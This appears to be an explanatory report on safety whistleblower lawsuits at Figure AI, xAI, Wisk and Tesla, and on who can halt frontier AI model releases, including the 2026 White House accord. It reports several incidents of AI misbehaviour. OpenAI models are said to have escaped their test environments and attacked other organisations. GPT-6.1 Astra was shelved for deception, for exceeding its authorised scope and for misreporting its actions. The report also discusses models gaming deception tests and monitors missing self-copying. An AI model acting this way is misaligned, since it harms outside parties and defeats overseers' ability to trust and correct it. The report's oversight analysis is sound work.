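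Most public information about these disputes comes from the complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account, and lawyers write it to win the case. The four plaintiffs' accounts of what happened inside the companies are allegations until a court has heard the evidence.

### Gruendel and Figure's robots

Figure AI, a California company, builds human-shaped robots for factories and homes. Gruendel, its head of product safety, had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety when he started in October 2024. Of the four, he came closest to being a safety reviewer, because Figure hired him to judge risk.

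Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises Gruendel's complaint. He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. He also alleges that Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Without written requirements, a reviewer has little to test a product against, and any objection can look like a personal opinion.

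In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a second plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. Gruendel then sent him a shorter version and got no answer. Figure also showed investors a detailed safety plan, which they liked, and later weakened it. Gruendel warned the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

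In July he measured how hard the robot could hit. He calculated that the force was 20 times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The next day, Figure praised his work and told him he was getting a $10,000 raise. He then warned Adcock in writing that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, again without a reply, and told Edelberg to move staff away from the robots at once. In one incident, a malfunctioning robot had punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash.

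Gruendel also pushed for an emergency-stop button, which the company first supported and then largely abandoned. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, five weeks after the review that came with his raise. The official reason was a "change in business direction", according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post with dates from the complaint. A Figure spokesperson later told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

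The two explanations could both be true, but Figure will have to explain why it gave a raise to someone whose work was poor. Its lawyers may point out that Gruendel praised the company's approach to safety in a public post on 30 June, but that post was about the robot's battery, and he wrote it before the impact tests.

A court could check Gruendel's central warning fairly easily, since Figure presumably kept the test data. But the risk depends on exposure and the chance of avoiding harm as well as the force of a blow, as in the car industry's hazard ratings. Figure could argue that its robots don't move fast enough in normal use to hit that hard, or that people stay out of reach. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as alleged, would make the second argument difficult.

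Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims retaliation under two sections of California's Labor Code, as well as wrongful termination. A year later, his claims had not gone to trial, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). In November 2026 Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do hours of chores in any home within about six months, though consumer sales would have to wait until the company had proved it safe and reliable. Figure's current model, unveiled in October 2025, is newer than the one Gruendel tested.

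### Nine months of objections at xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He built software that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. He began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, that December, and moved full-time to the AI safety team only in July 2025. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, lists his objections.

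| When | What Kim raised | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| Mid-2025 | Grok was biased, including in how it treated racial groups | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
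| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination by the model | The legal department and the head of model development, with a copy to Ba |
| 12 September 2025 | A progress update on the safety project | Musk |

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis. Kim alleges that Ba later gave Hendrycks one reason after another. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no reply.

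Kim describes Ba as openly hostile to safety work and Musk as supportive of it. According to the complaint, Ba misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU rules required, and Musk had to intervene. This account helps Kim because it means he was defending the chief executive's own policy. But Kim also writes that Musk wanted the models to reject anything he considered "woke", and that xAI's clumsy attempt to correct for this led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025. The company blamed the incident on bad code. Kim's claims about Musk may make it hard for a jury to see him as simply an ally of the safety team.

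Events have partly supported Kim's warnings. He had told Ba that the model was biased, and the Hitler episode showed that xAI had poor control over what Grok wrote about ethnic groups. His lawyers also cite the later scandal over sexual deepfakes, including images of children. The scandal is weaker evidence that he foresaw Grok's problems, because most of the objections he lists were about bias and weapons.

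Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He brought two claims for retaliation under the Labor Code and one each for wrongful termination, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith. The good-faith claim rests partly on his allegation that xAI also wanted to stop his shares from vesting. That second motive wouldn't necessarily defeat the retaliation claims, because his reports need only have contributed to his dismissal.

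California's general whistleblower statute requires him to connect the warnings to a law, which is his harder task because much of what worried him may have been legal. His lawyers cite a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to people who intend violence, consumer-protection law, and a passage in California's Government Code stating that AI "should" not discriminate. That passage is worded more like a statement of aims than a prohibition.

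California's AI law, SB 53, took effect three and a half months after Ba dismissed him. The law might have covered his warnings about biological weapons, at least once he had joined the safety team, but racial bias would not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No ruling or settlement in the case is publicly known. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, shortly before he sued. xAI's lawyers will probably mention this if Hendrycks testifies, although he was on Kim's side before either of them had a lawsuit to win.

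### O'Neill's two reports at Wisk

Wisk is developing an electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) air taxi that carries four passengers and no pilot, and hopes to begin service by 2030. O'Neill managed software engineers there and, according to Electrek's *Lawsuit claims Boeing-backed Wisk rushed eVTOL software testing*, reportedly led the integration of software for the aircraft's vehicle management system. Software faults matter more than usual on this aircraft because nobody on board can take over.

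O'Neill alleges that Wisk cut back FAA-required software testing to meet a 2025 flight deadline. AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Wisk missed the deadline anyway. O'Neill filed two internal safety reports. Electrek dates her dismissal to 31 March 2025, 12 days after she used the company's safety-reporting system and 10 days after she raised the matter directly. The Next Web's *Boeing’s autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (2026) says only that it came "weeks" after her second report.

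O'Neill's objection has a stronger basis than Curtis Ewbank's proposal for synthetic airspeed on the 737 MAX, which no regulation required. If the FAA required certain tests and Wisk skipped them, the test records should show it. Much may depend on when the tests were due. An aircraft can fly experimentally without anyone aboard long before the regulator certifies it for passengers, so Wisk might argue that it had postponed the tests rather than dropped them. O'Neill could reply that a failure in flight-critical software can also hurt people on the ground.

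She sued Wisk and Boeing in Santa Clara County Superior Court about 15 months after losing her job. State law gave her much more time than the 90 days the federal aviation statute allows.

O'Neill alleges discrimination as well as retaliation and wrongful termination, so a court could rule for her because of how Wisk treated her personally, without deciding anything about the software tests. Boeing declined to comment, according to O'Kane's *Boeing-owned Wisk Aero accused of firing manager who raised safety concerns*.

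### One manager for 38 Tesla test operators

Medrano's complaint is about supervision, which investigators also found to be weak at Uber. He managed the people who sat in Tesla's cars in Houston during tests of its Full Self-Driving software. His job included checking clips of their driving and going on weekly ride-alongs, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*.

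He alleges that he was the only manager for 38 operators who worked three shifts around the clock. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports that Tesla's own baseline was one manager for every 15 operators and that other cities had several safety leads on each shift. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* also reports that there was one manager, but for 38 vehicles rather than 38 operators.

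By Tesla's baseline, Houston needed three managers. A single manager who spent an hour a week in the car with each operator would use up nearly a full working week and have no time to watch the clips. That manager would also be off duty for most of the day. Medrano says that he once woke to answer a call about a crash, and that human resources advised him to use his phone's Do Not Disturb mode. That would have left nobody to answer such calls while he slept.

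Having fewer operators per supervisor does not by itself ensure good supervision. Uber had roughly 16 operators for each supervisor in Tempe, close to Tesla's baseline, and its supervisors still rarely looked at the recordings. Medrano's allegation is more serious because, if it is true, even a diligent manager could not have done the job properly.

Engadget reports that Medrano managed the team from October 2024 to 1 May 2025, so he must have raised his concerns in the roughly seven months before he lost the job. He sued for unlawful retaliation in federal court in Houston, and news of the suit came out in July 2026. If he is relying on the federal car statute, he had to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of his dismissal before suing. Tesla had not replied to Engadget's request for comment by the time of publication.

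Tesla launched its driverless taxi service in Houston in April 2026. A company needs reliable reports from its test operators to know whether the software is ready, and poor supervision makes those reports less trustworthy. However, a shortage of managers during testing a year earlier doesn't show that the later service was unsafe.

### What power the four had

None of the four is known to have held a veto.

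| | Was judging safety the person's main job? | Last known warning or update before dismissal | Employer's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruendel, Figure AI | Yes | A few days | Dismissed for poor performance; allegations false |
| Kim, xAI | Only from July 2025 | 3 days | No immediate response |
| O'Neill, Wisk | No, she managed software engineers | 10 days | Boeing declined to comment |
| Medrano, Tesla | Partly, he supervised test operators | Within about 7 months | No reply when Engadget published |

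All four first complained internally. O'Neill used a formal reporting system, while the others wrote or spoke to executives, lawyers or human resources. A dated report in a formal system can help in court because it makes it hard for an employer to deny that it knew. Kim would find it much harder to prove exactly what he told Ba in January 2025 if he said it aloud.

The reporting system only collected objections and gave O'Neill no power to hold up the flight. Gruendel likewise could measure the force of a blow but could not order people away from the robot. All four could only advise, because the managers who received their warnings could ignore them without giving a reason.

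Kim was also criticising someone who had the power to dismiss him. His report on the model's bias went to Ba, who opposed the safety work. Under a rule like Millstone's, which had senior executives review proposed discipline in advance, someone other than Ba would have had to approve the dismissal, and Hendrycks could have objected before it took effect. The rule would have protected Kim only if whoever had to approve the dismissal was willing to contradict a founder.

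### What a short gap between complaint and dismissal proves

A short gap between a complaint and a dismissal is often the best evidence an employee has at the start of a case, since the employer holds most of the documents. Under one of the California Labor Code sections that Gruendel relies on, courts presume retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm DDG. The employer can rebut that presumption with evidence.

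For Gruendel, the 90-day period begins in early June 2025 and includes all his warnings after the impact tests. For Kim, who cites the same section, it begins in mid-June, so it covers the written report on discrimination but not his complaints from the previous winter. Medrano is suing in Texas, where California's presumption would not ordinarily help him.

Timing is most persuasive as evidence of retaliation when little else has changed. Figure praised Gruendel and raised his pay in late July, then dismissed him in early September. The known change between those dates is the series of written safety warnings he gave. Figure can weaken the inference that it dismissed him for the warnings by producing records of a failed project or a reorganisation from those five weeks, especially if the records were written before the warnings.

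A short gap between a complaint and a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation when the person complains often. Suppose an engineer raises a concern every two weeks, and the company dismisses that person on a random day for an unrelated reason. The latest complaint will be a week old on average and never more than two weeks old. Safety reviewers object often as part of their job, so timing alone is weaker evidence for a reviewer than for someone like O'Neill, who filed two reports. Kim's three-day gap is also less striking than it looks, because he had been objecting for nine months and the event three days before his dismissal was a progress update.

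A single problem can also lead to both the complaint and the dismissal. When a project runs late, managers may cut tests, which gives engineers something to report, and may also lose patience with colleagues or look for jobs to eliminate. At Wisk, a missed deadline could have led to both O'Neill's reports and a quarrel about her performance. Retaliation would still be possible, but the timing of her dismissal alone could not prove it.

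A long gap between an objection and a job loss doesn't rule out retaliation either. A manager who wants to punish someone for objecting can wait for the next round of layoffs, and waiting 91 days avoids California's presumption of retaliation.

Other evidence can distinguish between these possibilities. A court can ask who decided on the dismissal, when they first discussed it, and whether they had read the warning. It can also compare the objector with colleagues who had similar appraisals but didn't object. Changing explanations usually hurt an employer's case, so Kim's lawyers stress the reasons Ba allegedly gave Hendrycks. But Kim learned of those reasons from Hendrycks, so the court would need to hear from Hendrycks or Ba directly.

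### Objections that never become lawsuits

Four lawsuits in nine months can't establish that technology companies routinely dismiss people who object, because people whose managers accept their objections have no reason to sue. Three invented companies illustrate the problem.

| | Objections in a year | Accepted | Objectors dismissed | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 200 | 190 | 1 | 1 |
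| Company B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Company C | 0, because everyone is afraid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company A accepts 95% of objections, and C may be the most dangerous of the three, but someone who counts lawsuits would rate A and B as equally bad and C as the best. This is a selection problem, because the cases outsiders can see differ systematically from the ones they can't.

Most objections that end badly don't reach a court either. Robbie Miller left Uber for another job after his email, and the Boeing manager who lost a promotion interview kept working. Some employees settle privately before filing, and others can't find a lawyer. Lawyers may be more willing to represent a highly paid engineer with unvested shares than a test operator, because the engineer has more to recover. The lawsuits therefore leave out both successes and failures, and adjusting the count up or down wouldn't correct for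 this.

News coverage also affects which cases become known. Two of the four employers are run by Elon Musk, and a third belongs to Boeing. This could reflect how these companies treat their staff, but they are also large or famous, and reporters watch them closely. A little-known robot maker could dismiss its head of safety without the case being reported.

Lawsuits can reveal how a particular objection failed, because each side can demand the other's internal messages and question witnesses under oath, which outsiders can rarely do. If Gruendel proves his account, he will have shown that a company can hire a head of product safety, approve his plan and still dismiss him within days of a serious warning, though not how often this happens.

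To measure how often people lose their jobs after raising a safety objection, a company would need to record every objection, the decision on it, and whether the person who raised it was still in the same job a year later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence forms already contain part of this information. Large AI developers also have some of it in the reports on employees' concerns that SB 53 requires them to give their directors. They could publish the totals without naming anyone.

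## Frontier AI companies: who can stop a model's release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have each published a policy on testing new models for dangerous abilities. The policies also describe, in varying detail, who judges the results. Management at all three companies decides whether to release a model, though OpenAI also has a committee of directors that can overrule management.

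### OpenAI's chief executive and its safety committee

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test each new model for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the decision and can overrule the group. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, so the reviewers depend for their positions on the people most likely to want the release.

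At OpenAI, the main check on the chief executive, Sam Altman, is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

The power of OpenAI's safety committee to stop a release became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI made several commitments to win the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. The committee belongs to the foundation, and it can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its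 chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

This is a real veto, and its holders don't report to the chief executive. But when the commitments took effect, the committee's other members also sat on the company's board, which must consider revenue in its other decisions. The members are also part-time directors who learn about a model mostly from the managers who want to launch it. A committee in that position can be independent and still miss a problem, as NASA's senior officials did before the Challenger launch.

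### Anthropic's scaling officer and its trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 versions, staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy, both had to approve the release. On paper, the officer could block a release the chief executive wanted.

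In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief executive would find it much harder to push out a co-founder than an ordinary safety manager. But Kaplan also owns part of the company and helps lead the research that produces its models. He would not meet I3, the car industry's strictest level of independence.

Employees who think Anthropic is breaking the policy can report it to the officer anonymously. If the complaint is about the officer, it can go to the board. Anthropic has promised not to retaliate against people who use this channel, and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

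The channel covers breaches of the policy, so it becomes less useful if the policy requires less. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its central promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Employees can therefore no longer use the channel to report a breach of that promise. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that stopping while its competitors carried on would achieve little.

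The Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct control over a release. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of the company's directors, but they don't approve individual models. If they thought a release was reckless, they could press the directors to intervene, and over time choose directors who would replace the chief executive. This could work against a company that keeps ignoring its safety reviewers, but it's too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

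### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind has published the least about who decides whether to release a model. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body judges whether the case is good enough to allow general release.

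The February 2025 version of the framework named three bodies that might approve the company's response: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, has led the first, and the chief operating officer has co-chaired the second. Senior managers therefore run the bodies that check the work, much as they do with Waymo's Safety Board. The framework does not specify whose decision stands if a council objects and the chief executive disagrees.

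The chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also stepped down by early August 2026, according to a headline in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Rules that name councils instead of people can stay in place when the leader changes, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell who would have to sign off.

| | Who decides | Who advises | Who else could block a release | Do the reviewers answer to the executive who decides? |
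|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | The advisers do; the committee doesn't |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | The board, through its general powers | Yes, including the officer |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Safety and research staff | Senior Google executives and the parent company's board | Apparently yes |

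### GPT-4o and the exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Managers had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

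The tests took place, and OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's risks low enough for release under its own rules. The rushed process was still a bad sign, because a tester who needed three more weeks would find it hard to ask for them after the invitations had gone out.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned the week GPT-4o launched. They led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and the company had promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities over years, so GPT-4o's schedule may have had little to do with his decision.

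People who left could not always say why they had left. Vox reported that month that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

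Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. On 23 May OpenAI began releasing former employees from the agreements, and removed the terms from its exit papers.

A safety reviewer who loses an argument inside a company can still resign and tell people why. Under OpenAI's agreements, doing so could cost employees money, and for some the amount was most of what they owned. Because each agreement was secret, someone considering a job there also couldn't learn from the people who had left.

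Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former employees of AI companies who signed the "right to warn" open letter of June 2024. Six of the 13 withheld their names. The signers asked AI companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. They also asked companies to support open criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.

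### Two emails before OpenAI's models escaped

OpenAI's employees were freer to speak by 2026, but their warnings still had little effect. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees told top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

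Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. In a post titled *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus calls for OpenAI's management to be replaced and for the board to be held liable if it does nothing.

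Reporters saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. It's less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks, since it might have revealed an escape only after it had begun, but an early alarm could have limited the damage. The executives had months to act, whereas Robbie Miller's superiors at Uber had five days.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. Employees said Altman was not closely involved. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, replied that OpenAI took every concern seriously and had dedicated channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster.

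Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and directors since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. This suggests that telling the board about a problem is not enough to get it fixed. But the concerns were mostly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they don't show how directors would respond to a warning about a particular model.

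### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal that held

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two related models, Sol and Luna, later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes that model as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

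Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

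Suppose a user asks such a model to correct one file in a company's accounts. The model also changes three other files, which breaks the first rule, and then reports that it corrected only the one, which breaks the second. Breaking both rules is worse than breaking either alone, because a user who gets a false report has no reason to look for the other changes.

#### Who made the decision

The news coverage doesn't show who made the decision. Jain explained it, but neither Ray nor Kanchwala identifies her as the person who made it. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and Altman or his delegate would have decided. The Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release, but the news reports don't mention the committee.

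If Altman agreed with the safety team as soon as he saw the results, the episode shows that OpenAI's management will sometimes give up a launch. That is encouraging, but an uncontested refusal is a weak test of a reviewer's power, so we would still know little about what would happen if he disagreed. If the committee overruled him, then the veto that OpenAI promised the two attorneys general works.

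#### Why this refusal may have succeeded

The testers had measured the new model and found that it scored worse than the one already on sale. An executive can more easily dismiss a worry that monitoring is inadequate than a result like that, and OpenAI's executives apparently did dismiss the two emails. The head of safety systems also supported the testers' objection, and has more standing than two employees writing on their own.

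The cancellation also did OpenAI fairly little harm, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Launching a more deceptive model would have been unusually risky at the time, because OpenAI's earlier models had recently attacked other organisations and the public was watching. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman delayed the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who might have disliked another scandal even more than a late product.

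A safety reviewer may not have these advantages next time. It would be harder to stop the release of a model that is months ahead of a competitor's if the test result were ambiguous and there were no recent disaster in the news.

#### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the refusal delayed the next Astra model by only a few weeks. In the meantime, Pusateri said that the company had slowed some of its AI research and was revising its plans to strengthen safeguards. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, states that OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

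These changes don't show how engineers corrected the two faults in the model. They could have retrained it, started again from an earlier version or added software that blocks unauthorised actions. Retraining carries a particular risk, because a model trained against a test for deception may learn to pass it while still deceiving people elsewhere. The best evidence of improvement would come from comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled model on new tests of the same two faults. The pass mark would also have to stay the same, because a few weeks is enough time for a company to make a good fix or to persuade itself to accept a lower standard.

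### Coxon, Robinson and the argument about leaving

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, the month OpenAI cancelled its launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the company's current models low-risk.

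Hubinger accepts much of the warning but defends the current products. These positions are consistent, since a company can sell fairly safe models today while racing towards dangerous ones. But Hubinger's answer leaves Coxon's complaint about the company's conduct largely unanswered, and an estimate of 10% seems a better argument for a strong safety veto than against one.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI slows down when necessary, but one cancellation can't show that its usual process is sound, and Robinson had seen how the company prepared its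 safety evidence for many releases. Neither resignation is known to have stopped a model.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

Safety staff have a reasonable case for leaving. A respected safety team helps a company recruit, raise money and reassure politicians, even if managers ignore the team's advice. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which speeds up the AI race. People who leave can speak more freely, especially now that OpenAI has dropped its old exit terms, and they could work for regulators or outside auditors, who are short of experts.

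The case for safety employees staying is that someone has to run the tests. OpenAI could not have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception if nobody had measured its deception. If the most cautious employees resign, companies are unlikely to stop building models and might hire replacements who object less. Insiders also see problems months before outsiders do. OpenAI's executives ignored a written warning from two employees, but they would not have received it if those employees had already left.

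Whether it makes sense to resign probably depends on the job. An employee who can delay a release, or who reports results to someone who can, loses a lot of influence by leaving. Someone whose findings managers routinely disregard loses much less, and may be helping the company's reputation by staying. It also depends on how many people leave. A company can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but if half of a safety team threatened to resign over a particular launch, the threat could work as an informal veto. Such a threat would be hard to organise, though, and could be used only once or twice.

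Staying makes most sense for reviewers who have decided in advance what would make them leave. Otherwise each disappointment can seem too small to resign over, and their own standards shift with the company's.

### What the White House accord requires

The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

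The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. Its controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
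3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies have agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

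It is slightly odd that a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor will check. Hiring early could help if the auditor is allowed to criticise weak standards, but it could also let the company write standards it already knows it will pass.

#### Who selects the auditor

Each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the field experiment. The accord includes nothing like the experiment's random assignment of auditors or its repeat measurements.

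The accord also doesn't say who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the accord does have this gap. One company could keep the promise with a six-month investigation and another with a two-week review of documents.

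#### What happens if the auditor objects

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss a model copying itself to an outside server. The company plans to release a new model in ten days.

The auditor reports the problem to the board committee, so the finding doesn't have to pass through the executive who wants the launch, as it did at Thiokol and Cruise. This reporting line is the most valuable part of the design. The committee must then see that the company fixes the problem. But the accord doesn't require the company to fix it before releasing the model, or require anyone to tell the government or the public about the objection. The auditor's task is to judge the controls, so the auditor may not have a formal opinion on whether this particular model should ship.

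Who can stop a release depends on the company. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could halt it under the company's commitments to the attorneys general. Anthropic's directors could do the same through their ordinary powers, and the trust can appoint most of them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that blocked his launch.

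The auditor could end the contract or refuse to sign a favourable report. The company could also decline to renew the contract and look for a more agreeable auditor. If the contract keeps the findings confidential, the next auditor might not learn why the last one left. A duty to publish the reason whenever an auditor and a company stop working together would help, because it would make it harder for the company to shop quietly for a replacement.

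No government body enforces any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

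The voluntary approach has a clear advantage in speed. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, but six companies should have outside auditors within about three months of signing a short document. Companies could also make the promise legally binding. If a large developer stated in its published safety framework that it would not release a model while an auditor's serious objection remained open, releasing the model anyway would violate SB 53.
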